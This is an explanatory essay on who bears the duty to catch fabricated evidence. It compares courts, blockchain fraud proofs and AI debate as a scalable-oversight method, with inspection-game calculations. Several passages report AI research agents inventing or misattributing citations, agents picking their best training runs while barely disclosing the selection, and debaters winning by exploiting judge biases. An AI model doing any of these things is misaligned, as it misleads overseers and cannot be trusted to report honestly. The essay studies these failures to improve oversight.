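# Making adversaries responsible for catching fabricated evidence, in human institutions and in AI oversight

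## Who has to notice that evidence is false

Courts, scientific journals, software companies and AI developers all act on evidence that somebody else produced. Some of it is false, and each institution has rules, or at least habits, for who should notice: the party offering the evidence, a rival who wants it rejected, the person deciding, or someone brought in to check. AI has made the question more pressing, since a model can now write a heavily sourced report much faster than anyone can read the sources. One line of research proposes using a second model to expose the first model's falsehoods, much as courts expect opposing lawyers to expose falsehoods in each other's evidence.

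Suppose an AI research agent, a model that searches the web and writes up what it finds, gives its overseer a report on a drug's safety. The report relies on 99 cited papers, three of which do not exist. The overseer has time to look up ten. If the overseer picks them at random, the chance of including at least one of the fake papers is only about 28%.

Those numbers are plausible. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents of the 2024–2025 generation gave in their answers. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, and Google's research agent supplied 113 addresses per query. Newer models seem to invent fewer references. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology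 I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search the literature for eight research projects. They found that 3% of the references from mid-2025 systems pointed to no real paper. ChatGPT Pro 5.5, a 2026 model, invented none, though the team tried it on only one project. But citations can also mislead in other ways, some of them much more common.

### What can be wrong with a citation

A *fabrication* is evidence that someone made up or altered, such as an invented paper. An opponent (a party that gains if the overseer rejects the report) can usually expose an invented paper by searching for it and failing to find it. A failed search is weaker proof than it seems, though, because real pages go offline. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were dead, and about two thirds of those had once led to real pages. An opponent that reported every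 dead link as an invention would have made a *false accusation* more often than not. If a scientist made up the measurements in a real paper, an opponent that opens the paper will find what the report described, and only the laboratory's raw data could reveal the fabrication.

*Misrepresentation* is real evidence cited for something it does not show. Someone can catch it by reading the source, but not by merely confirming that the source exists. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) graded the citations of eleven commercial and three open models. For every commercial model, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, yet the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The grader, itself a language model, counted uncertain cases as failures, which probably makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. When the researchers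 let GPT-5.4 do more research by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17%.

Numbers are misattributed in the same way. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. So the simple check on the drug report, confirming that all 99 papers exist, would miss most errors of this kind.

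A wrong year or a misspelt author's name is usually an *honest error*. In Hell and colleagues' sample from the mid-2025 systems, 64% of references were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the title, the journal or the link. An opponent with the paper in hand can point out a wrong digit but cannot tell whether someone mistyped it or altered it deliberately. For an AI system, the best one can do at present may be to find where the error entered. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of that component's errors were statements that its notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. A developer can use these findings to make repairs, but they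 do not show whether anything like intent lay behind the errors.

The report could also mislead if all 99 papers were real and accurately described but the agent left out twenty others that found the drug harmful. Checking the cited sources would not reveal this, so the opponent has to find the missing papers. The agent need not plan such *one-sided selection*. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) traces it to the search process, in which early findings influence the agent's later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that research agents were highly one-sided on contested questions even when they cited thoroughly. Sometimes the missing material was never public. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and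 mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. An opponent could discover this only from the records of the discarded runs.

### Who could do the checking

The *producer*, whoever offers the evidence, can often check it with the least effort. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model called the tool but kept returning addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Self-checking can help when the producer is careless, but a producer that benefits from fabricated evidence has no reason to run the tool. The tool also would not detect a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

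Unlike a dishonest producer, an opponent has a motive to expose false evidence. Whether it can do so depends on *source access*, the ability to inspect the original material behind the evidence. A library subscription may be enough for published papers, but inspecting a laboratory's raw data or a company's internal files requires someone's cooperation or a court order.

The *judge* (a court, an editor, a human overseer, sometimes a weaker AI model) can also look for falsehoods directly. The overseer of the drug report has no time for that, and an AI judge's verdict can depend on which model is used. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which an AI judge had audited 135 agent-written papers and passed 21 of them for integrity. When a different model regraded 30 of the papers with the same rubric, it passed twice as many of those 30 as the first judge had.

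The remaining option is an independent checker with no stake in the outcome. The same team built one, a plain program that tries to match each number in a paper to the experiment described in the surrounding text. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest too. Anyone who read "not verified" as "false" would therefore have rejected more sound claims than bad ones. A checker like this is probably most useful for reducing the number of claims that others must check, or as a *backstop*, a check that still runs when whoever has the main responsibility fails.

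A rule that names a party to check evidence must also specify what that party has to do. Suppose the overseer brings in a second agent as a rival to the first. If the second agent may object to any of the 99 citations, it has a right to challenge, which it may never use. If the overseer also rewards it for each objection that holds up, it has a reason to look, but only where it expects the reward to justify the effort. Under a *duty to detect*, the agent must look for fabrications and is penalized for any it misses. The distinction matters most when the second agent raises no objection. Its silence is almost no evidence that the citations are genuine if it had only a right to challenge, and stronger evidence if it had a duty, but only if somebody eventually discovers the misses, since otherwise the agent is never penalized. A duty also gives the agent a reason to object to everything unless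 it is penalized for false accusations too.

The legal burden of proof is different from a duty to detect false evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes it as assigning responsibility for raising issues, producing evidence and persuading the factfinder. A party can meet that burden without checking the other side's exhibits for forgeries. The burden also does not guarantee access to evidence, and a right to challenge evidence is of little use without access. In the AI-related cases the article examines, obstacles to obtaining evidence frequently decided whether a claim could proceed, and a developer may have updated or retired the model in dispute.

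### Scalable oversight and debate

The overseer in the example is short of time. In harder cases, an overseer would also lack the knowledge to tell a sound paper from a bad one after reading it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines *scalable oversight* as the search for ways to supervise a model whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Much of the worry concerns training, in which developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce what the raters like. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this teaches the model to sound truthful if the raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. Asking the model to justify itself may not help, because humans may be unable to judge the justification either (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025).

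*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes one of the best-known proposals, a zero-sum game called *debate*. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most important flaw in the other's answer.

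The proposal rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar should expect to be caught, and training the models against each other should push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treated the conjecture as an empirical question for each setting. The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* is pessimistic about it, because a false argument about economics may take one sentence to make and a short textbook to refute, and each page gives the liar something new to attack. One commenter replied that long arguments deserve the extra suspicion, since each added step could be wrong. That is fair as a general rule, but it doesn't help a debater whose long argument is right.

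Fabricated evidence is a further difficulty for debate. As the 2018 paper acknowledges, debate works only if the material that debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. On the demonstration website that accompanied OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the proposal, two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may lie in anything they say, but each can reveal one pixel, which the site guarantees is genuine. Michael and colleagues built a similar guarantee into their experiments by highlighting quotations that matched the source text word for word. Such a *verified quote* rules out invented wording, but the opponent must still expose misleading selection. The 99 citations in the drug report come with no guarantee. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for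 Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman expects debaters to back their factual claims with evidence such as code that the judge can run or links to papers, but a link helps only if somebody follows it.

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. In the standard version, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge can ask questions but must uncover the truth without an opponent's help, roughly like the overseer alone with the report. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate, but not consultancy, improved human judges' answers, while results for AI judges were mixed.

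In a debate, the judge still has to help detect false evidence. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues never read the story under discussion, but they could question the debaters, demand proof of a particular point and decide when to stop. Under the 2018 proposal, judges would automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, partly because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and partly because a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. So even when an opponent exposes a fabrication, the judge has to recognise that the accusation is correct. Debaters may also learn to win by exploiting the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking.

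### The comparison with courts

The legal analogy dates from the original proposal, when OpenAI likened the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. They also noted that a lawyer has to argue the client's side, whereas the models in their game choose their own answers and may even agree.

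In a post called *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters to avoid the types of argument that American federal evidence rules restrict, or having a mediator remove those arguments before the debate's judge sees them. Federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, but there are exceptions, many of which exist because jurors are fallible. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value as proof. Other rules limit the use of character evidence, out-of-court statements, and a witness's religious beliefs or past convictions.

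A reply to O'Keefe's post called the idea sensible but warned that rules specialised for deciding guilt or innocence may not generalise. The rules O'Keefe lists are also of limited use against false evidence, because they mostly guard against genuine evidence that a jury would overrate. An invented clinical trial would mislead a jury more than most evidence, but Rule 403 doesn't help until somebody discovers that the trial is invented. A mediator could look up all 99 papers before the overseer saw the report, but it would then be acting as an independent checker, a role that Rule 403 doesn't provide for.

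Michael and colleagues ask whether adversarial litigation is a good model. Its critics complain that results depend on the advocates' skill and tricks, and that American prosecutors have more money than the defence, help from the police and forensic laboratories, and better access to the crime scene. Lawyers can hold back evidence to ambush the other side. Trials grow so long and costly that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interest, and hostile treatment of witnesses can distort the facts. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate runs the investigation and presents the evidence instead. Michael and colleagues doubt that AI developers can copy this, because they would first have to train a model to seek the truth impartially, which is the problem that debate is meant to solve. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on the design of online reporting systems,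 describes mixed findings on which procedure yields more accurate decisions, so the legal record does not clearly favour the magistrate.

Some of the critics' complaints look easier to fix with models than with lawyers. A long automated debate is far more practical than a long trial, and a developer can have the same model argue both sides, which Michael and colleagues suggest may remove differences in skill and in access to information. They seem right about skill, but access is less straightforward. In their experiments, both debaters could read the whole story. With the drug report, a second copy of the research agent has the same abilities as the first but took no part in the search. Unless the developer gives it the search logs, it has no record of which papers the first copy read and left out, and it has to look up the 99 citations one at a time.

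## When it pays an opponent to check

Looking up 99 citations takes time, and an opponent that expects to find nothing wrong has little reason to do it. Economists analyse this problem with the *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to make the effort to check. The players are usually a criminal and the police, but the model applies equally well to a producer and an opponent.

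### The inspection game

Suppose a producer offers one piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result in a lawsuit. A producer who fabricates the evidence gains g if nobody notices and loses L if the opponent exposes the fabrication. Honest evidence brings zero. The opponent can pay c to check, and gains r if it catches a fabrication, perhaps because it then wins the disputed point. If the opponent misses a fabrication, it loses s, plus a penalty d if it had a duty to detect. Assume for now that a check always finds a fabrication and that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

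If the opponent checked everything, the producer would never fabricate and the checks would be wasted. Once the opponent stopped checking, the producer would again gain by fabricating. The game is stable only when both sides randomise, with the producer fabricating with probability p and the opponent checking with probability q. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Each player must then be indifferent between its two options, since otherwise it would always take the better one.

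On average, checking brings the opponent pr − c, and not checking brings it −p(s + d). Setting the two equal gives

p = c/(r + s + d)

Fabricating brings the producer (1 − q)g − qL on average, and honesty brings it zero. Setting these equal gives

q = g/(g + L)

Suppose a check costs $400 (c), r and s are $2,000 each, and d is zero. Then p is 400/4,000, so the producer fabricates one time in ten. If it fabricated less often, an average check would be worth less than $400 and the opponent would stop checking. Raising d, the penalty for missing a fabrication, to $4,000 doubles the denominator and halves p to 5%. With no penalty but checks at $40 each, p would be 1%. If c is larger than r, s and d together, checking never pays and the producer can fabricate every time.

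### Penalties for the producer

Neither g nor L appears in the formula for p. If g and L are both $10,000, the opponent checks half the time. Raising L to $30,000 cuts checking to 25% and leaves fabrication at 10%, because the opponent responds to the heavier penalty by checking less. Successful fabrications therefore rise from 5% to 7.5% of all items. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls it a "strategic incentive effect" when a player's incentives change only the other player's behaviour.

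The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the opponent cannot commit in advance to how often it will check. If it could credibly promise to check slightly more than half of all items, it would deter the producer completely. With L at $30,000, a promise to check slightly more than a quarter would be enough, so heavier penalties would then make deterrence cheaper. Averaged over all items, checking half of them costs the opponent about $200 per item, the same as its average loss without a promise, while checking a quarter costs about $100.

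Tsebelis's result also holds only if the opponent's gains do not rise with the producer's penalty. Suppose the opponent receives a tenth of L on top of its usual $2,000. Raising L from $10,000 to $30,000 then raises r from $3,000 to $5,000, and p falls from 8% to 5.7%. Courts create this link when they make an offender pay the other side's legal fees. But in Noland, a 2025 California appeal involving invented citations, the court refused fees to an opponent that had not noticed the citations were invented.

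Real people may not play the equilibrium. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, designed a laboratory experiment to test whether heavier punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Related experiments and simulations suggest that punishment does deter people, because they reason less strategically than the theory assumes. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) instead replaces the fully rational players with a finite population whose strategies evolve. So heavier penalties may well reduce fabrication in practice, but they are a poor substitute for a motive to check when the opponent is free to respond by checking less.

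Paying the opponent more for catches can lead to more fabrication. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) derives the result in its title from the same game. Something like this could happen if the opponent can commit to a rate of checking. Suppose r is $4,000 and L is again $10,000. If the opponent checks slightly less than half of all items, the producer is still willing to fabricate every time, and the opponent earns about $800 per item after paying for its checks and for the fabrications it misses. Deterring the producer would cost the opponent $200 per item. An opponent paid through rewards can therefore prefer that the producer keep fabricating, a preference that a penalty for misses doesn't create.

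### Imperfect checks and two kinds of duty

Real checks miss things. Let k be the chance that a check finds a fabrication that is there. For an invented paper k may be close to 1, and for made-up measurements in a real paper it may be close to zero. The producer now faces exposure with probability qk, so the opponent has to check more often to have the same effect:

q = g/(k(g + L))

If this exceeds 1, no amount of checking deters the producer. With g and L equal, that happens when k is below 50%. Raising L to $30,000 lowers the threshold to 25%, so a heavier penalty can matter greatly when checks are unreliable, even under Tsebelis's assumptions.

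Imperfect checks also make the wording of the opponent's duty important. Under a duty to find, the opponent pays d whenever a fabrication gets past, even if it looked. A check then helps only when it succeeds, and the opponent is indifferent when

p = c/(k(r + s + d))

Under a duty to look, the opponent pays d only if a fabrication gets past and it never checked. Looking removes the penalty for certain, even if it finds nothing, so d no longer shrinks with k:

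p = c/(k(r + s) + d)

The table uses the same costs as before, with g at $10,000, L at $30,000 and d at $4,000 where there is a duty.

| Chance that a check succeeds (k) | Share of items checked (q) | Fabrication with no duty | Fabrication with a duty to find | Fabrication with a duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 83% | 33% | 17% | 7.7% |

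On these figures, a duty to look is clearly better once checks become unreliable. But the formula treats k as fixed, and an opponent can usually choose how carefully to look. If glancing at a paper's abstract satisfies the duty, an opponent will do only that, and k will fall. A duty to find at least gives the opponent a reason to look carefully. Which duty is better probably depends on whether anyone can tell a serious check from a token one.

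In both formulas, d is the penalty that the opponent expects, which may be far below the official fine because many missed fabrications are never discovered. If the fine is $40,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody else later finds the fabrication, d is $4,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, d is $400, and even with perfect checks p only falls from 10% to 9.1%. With no later check, d is zero however large the fine. A duty to detect therefore needs a later check that can find what the opponent missed. Repeating the opponent's search in the same database would add little. A good later check also puts the producer at direct risk, since it may expose a fabrication that got past the opponent.

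### The verifier's dilemma and planted errors

Designers of blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central authority, face a version of the same problem. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes systems in which computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Miners are also supposed to verify each other's blocks, but nobody pays them to. A miner that stops to verify a difficult block falls behind in the race, while one that skips the check may build on an invalid block and lose its reward. This is the *verifier's dilemma*, which Teutsch and Reitwießner blame for a split in the Bitcoin ledger that temporarily disrupted the network in July 2015.

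The dilemma gets worse as cheating becomes rarer. If one result in a million is false, a $400 check is worthwhile only if the checker gains at least $400 million by catching a false result rather than missing it. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that when verifiers can only accept or reject a result, no incentive scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one without randomising) in which both the supplier and the verifier act honestly. Penalties can reduce cheating but cannot eliminate it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) finds the same obstacle when verifiers must confirm that someone trained a machine-learning model as promised. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), a simulation study of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests that designers might improve such systems by ensuring that some transactions are invalid.

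Teutsch and Reitwießner had already built that idea into Truebit, a system in which people pay strangers to run large computations. A *solver* does the work, and anyone who puts down a deposit can act as a *verifier* and challenge the answer. Paying verifiers to check would not ensure that they checked properly, and a reward for finding mistakes would attract nobody who expected to find none. So Truebit offers a reward for finding mistakes and forces solvers to submit a wrong answer on average once in a thousand tasks.

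The solver commits to a right answer and a wrong one by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each. A random draw then determines which one it must submit. The draw combines a secret number the solver chose in advance with data from the next block, so the solver cannot predict the result and verifiers cannot see it before deciding whether to challenge. If a verifier challenges a planted error, the solver reveals the secret number and the right answer, the verifier collects a jackpot, and the customer still gets a correct result.

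In the inspection game, let m be the share of items with planted errors and J the jackpot. A perfect check is now worth at least mJ, even if the producer never fabricates anything. If mJ exceeds the cost of a check, c, the opponent always checks, and the producer has no reason to fabricate. But with one planted error per thousand items and checks that cost $400 each, the jackpot must exceed $400,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, most of it to attract verifiers.

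A jackpot also gives people a reason to claim it under several names. To discourage this, Truebit halves each claimant's payment with every additional claimant, so two get half each and three get a quarter each. A saboteur who finds a planted error could exploit this rule by challenging the error a hundred times under different names, reducing everyone's payment to almost nothing. Once discouraged verifiers had left, the saboteur could submit a false result. The proposed defence is for honest verifiers to choose tasks at random and estimate their income from the number of active deposits. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one examines any particular task is over 99%.

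Truebit also depends on judges being able to settle a dispute with little computation. The judges are Ethereum's miners, who could never repeat the whole task. The solver and challenger compare the state of the computation at a few checkpoints, find the first at which they disagree, and repeat the process within the interval leading up to it. With ten checkpoints per round, nine rounds narrow a billion-step computation to a single disputed step, and the judges run only that step. If the challenge was false, the challenger loses its deposit.

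Planted errors could help with documentary evidence too. Whoever plants a false citation knows immediately if the opponent missed it, so a duty to detect can be enforced before any real fabrication comes to light. But the planted items have to be indistinguishable from real fabrications. Truebit meets this requirement easily because verifiers see only the fingerprint of an answer and must do the computation themselves to check it. An opponent reading a report, however, might learn to recognise planted citations by their style and look for nothing else. Someone must also remove the planted citations before the judge relies on the report.

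*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the planted errors and jackpots. Instead, several parties would do the same computation, and each would submit a "proof of independent execution", a cryptographic record of intermediate steps mixed with a private secret, which makes it hard to copy someone else's work. Each party would then have a duty to check, and others could verify that it had done so. A comparable record for citations would have to show that the opponent had read the source and compared it with the claim, which is much harder to prove than having run a program.

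### Fraud proofs in use

Several large blockchain systems now rely on challengers to protect real money. An *optimistic rollup* processes transactions outside the main Ethereum network and posts the results to that network, which accepts a result unless somebody challenges it during a waiting period, usually about a week. The challenger shows that the result is wrong with a *fraud proof*, often by narrowing the dispute to one step, as in Truebit.

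Arbitrum, one of these rollups, originally allowed only approved validators to challenge results. Users had to trust these validators to watch for fraud, act on it and not collude with Arbitrum. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, Arbitrum opened challenges to everyone in early 2025 with a protocol called BoLD. Far more people can now challenge results, but the change doesn't require any of them to check for fraud.

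The incentives are also lopsided. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a forum post by a contributor to Cartesi, a rival system, points out that a successful cheat could take all the funds in a rollup, while an honest challenger who prevents the theft gets none of them. In the game's terms, g is enormous and r is small. The attacker can also file many false claims that the honest side has to answer. Working from a preliminary description of BoLD, the post calculates that giving the honest side a tenfold cost advantage would require an initial deposit of $1 million. Even then, the honest side would need about $100 million in reserve against an attacker willing to burn $1 billion. The author has an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but also criticises Cartesi's own protocol as slow.

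The post also describes a weakness in older two-player protocols. A dishonest player can defend a true claim and lose on purpose, which defeats the claim if the judge treats the loss as proof that it was false. Cartesi and BoLD deal with this by making players commit to every intermediate step of the computation, so nobody can defend a correct claim with incorrect steps.

On June 10, 2024, Optimism, another rollup, introduced fraud proofs that anyone could use. Two months later it returned to permissioned operation after audits found vulnerabilities, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, one of the system's main developers, explained the flaws and proposed fixes in *Upgrade Proposal #10*. One flaw would have let an attacker defeat a correct result by submitting a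 computation that ran one block too far. Another could have cost an honest challenger its deposit even though the dispute ended correctly. Mofi reported that nobody had exploited any of the flaws.

This episode tested the fallback more than the challengers. The auditors found the flaws, and the Optimism Foundation then switched on the fallback, which let only one trusted party post results. Customers had to restart their pending withdrawals, so one begun six days earlier would take 13 days in total. A commenter on the proposal worried that a system that often used its fallback would mostly rely on the honesty of the people in charge, which is what fraud proofs are supposed to avoid.

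Some operators don't leave the checking entirely to volunteers. The documentation of Base, a rollup, describes challengers that recompute the posted results and dispute any that are wrong. Anyone can run a challenger, and Base may run its own with access to a faster kind of proof. An operator loses its customers if a theft succeeds, so its s is much larger than a stranger's, though it would be unlikely to expose its own fraud. Other rollups have lacked a working challenge system. L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups, lists Kroma's proof system as not fully functional and warns that users of such projects depend on a single entity to post honest results.

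### Rival advocates before a judge

The inspection game leaves out most of what a judge does. A separate branch of economics studies how much a judge can learn from parties that each want to win, and in its best-known results rivalry helps the judge. Milgrom and Roberts, in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), first consider a single informed party that can withhold facts but cannot lie. A sophisticated judge who knows what the party wants, and what kinds of facts it could have disclosed, can assume the worst about any gap. The party then does best to reveal everything, since silence makes its case look weaker than it is. A naive judge would not draw that inference, but competition between parties can make up for this. If the parties know the facts and have sufficiently opposed interests, whoever would benefit from the truth will disclose it, and the judge will reach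 the same decision as with full information.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two self-interested parties. In the model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof. When neither party produces decisive evidence, the arbitrator can draw an inference from that silence and rule against the party that was more likely to have had such evidence if it existed. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds nothing can't make a comparable inference.

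In Dewatripont and Tirole's "Advocates" (1999), a judge cannot observe how hard an investigator works to find evidence and can make payment depend only on the final decision. A single investigator looking for evidence on both of two opposing causes has little reason to keep searching after finding evidence for one, because evidence for the other would cancel it out and the decision would be the same as if neither had been found. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning, do not face this conflict, and the judge can motivate them more cheaply.

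None of these results shows that rivals will expose forgeries. Milgrom and Roberts, like Shin, let a party stay silent but assume that whatever it discloses is true. Dewatripont and Tirole let advocates conceal evidence but not fabricate it. The judge can therefore trust every exhibit, and the opponent's job is to supply what is missing. Shin's inference from silence also fails if a party with no evidence can invent some.

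Later models allow for falsehood, and their results are less encouraging. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), the parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost, and an arbiter who understands those costs can partly allow for the exaggeration. Whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure works better depends on how much the arbiter cares about accuracy compared with the cost of testimony. The cost of misrepresentation gives much less protection against an AI model that can invent a citation for almost nothing. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020) study a sender who may run real experiments or manipulate the outcome, and a reader who sees the result but cannot tell which happened. The overseer reading the drug report is in a similar position.

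Even without forgery, neither rivalry nor neutral investigation is always more accurate. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a judge who weighs the most favourable evidence from each side with an idealised neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is unbiased. Kim finds that if both litigants can draw on the same source, only one of them searches it in equilibrium, so two rivals may not provide two independent checks.

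*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000) reports economic experiments that Block, Parker and colleagues ran over several years to compare proceedings controlled by the parties with proceedings controlled by the judge. The researchers also varied what each party knew. Under "private" information, roughly, one party holds a fact that the other knows nothing about, while under "correlated" information their knowledge overlaps. The researchers measured whether hidden facts came out and whether the decision was accurate. Judge-controlled procedure did better with private information, and party-controlled procedure did better with correlated information.

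The experiments concerned hidden facts, so they offer only indirect evidence about forged ones, but the results fit the idea that access to sources matters. An invented paper resembles the correlated case because both sides can search the same databases. Made-up laboratory measurements are closer to the private case, where a judge who can demand the raw data would probably do better.

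## Fake citations in court and the opposing lawyer's duty to check

Judges have found invented court decisions in written arguments, or briefs, that the opposing lawyer had already answered without noticing anything wrong. Such decisions should be among the easiest fabrications for an opponent to expose. American courts rely heavily on earlier decisions, so briefs cite past cases by name, volume and page, and both sides can look them up. A lawyer who discovers that the other side's leading case doesn't exist also usually has a good reason to tell the judge.

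### What the written rules require

The lawyer who signs a brief has the first responsibility for checking its citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and similar state rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they believe, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who believes a fake case is real can still break this rule by not looking it up.

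Lawyers also have a duty of candour to the court. States base their own codes on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* summarises Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules as saying that a lawyer should not make false statements to a court or offer evidence the lawyer knows to be false. It is hard to prove that a lawyer who trusted a chatbot knew the material was false, so Rule 11 and its equivalents are more useful against carelessness.

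Neither rule tells a lawyer to check the other side's citations. In *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), consulting attorney Joe Stephens concedes that California's rules don't explicitly require it either, though they do require lawyers to report credible evidence of another lawyer's dishonesty once they know of it. The UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a duty to report known, substantial misconduct but no duty to investigate. Because these reporting duties begin only when a lawyer knows of the misconduct, they give lawyers no reason to look for it, and a lawyer reluctant to report a colleague may avoid checking.

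Under the formal rules, the opponent may challenge citations but has no duty to detect fake ones. Since September 2025, several judges have tried to make opponents more responsible for catching them.

### Judges begin to blame the opponent

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Her lawyer had used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts, relied on other AI systems to check the results, and filed the briefs without reading them. A few of the cited cases did not exist. Most were real but did not contain the quoted words, and they often dealt with other subjects. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on why repeated motions for summary judgment are limited, but that decision never mentions summary judgment. Deleting the invented quotation would still have left the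 brief misrepresenting the case. The court refused to let the lawyer file corrected briefs and fined him $10,000.

The defendants won and asked for all their legal fees. The court refused because they had not alerted it to the fakes, which they seemed to have learned about from the court's own order, and because they had filed no statement of their fees. Commentators focused on the first reason. Bob Ambrogi, a legal journalist, wrote in LawSites that this might be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's AI fakes. Stephens took it as a sign that courts now regard detection as part of professional competence. The court's single paragraph on fees is weak support for that conclusion, since it mentions no duty to check and the missing statement of fees might have been enough to defeat the request.

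Two months later, in *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (2025), Judge Laurie Miller of Minnesota's Hennepin County District Court was more direct. She looked up the main cases each side had cited, found that several of the defendant's did not exist, and asked the plaintiff's lawyer why he had not noticed. He said he had not thought he needed to check because he believed he had the winning argument. His argument did win, and the judge denied the defendant's motion. In inspection-game terms, he had little to gain from catching the fakes and little to lose from missing them, so even an easy check did not seem worthwhile.

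The judge had to do the checking instead, and she objected that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". She called the opposing lawyer's failure to check troubling and told both sides that they were obliged to do "a basic cite-check" of each other's cases. But she did not sanction him, because he had not cited any fake cases himself. The defendant's lawyer had to pay $1,000 and give five presentations on the dangers of using AI in legal work, and the judge referred him to the state's disciplinary authorities.

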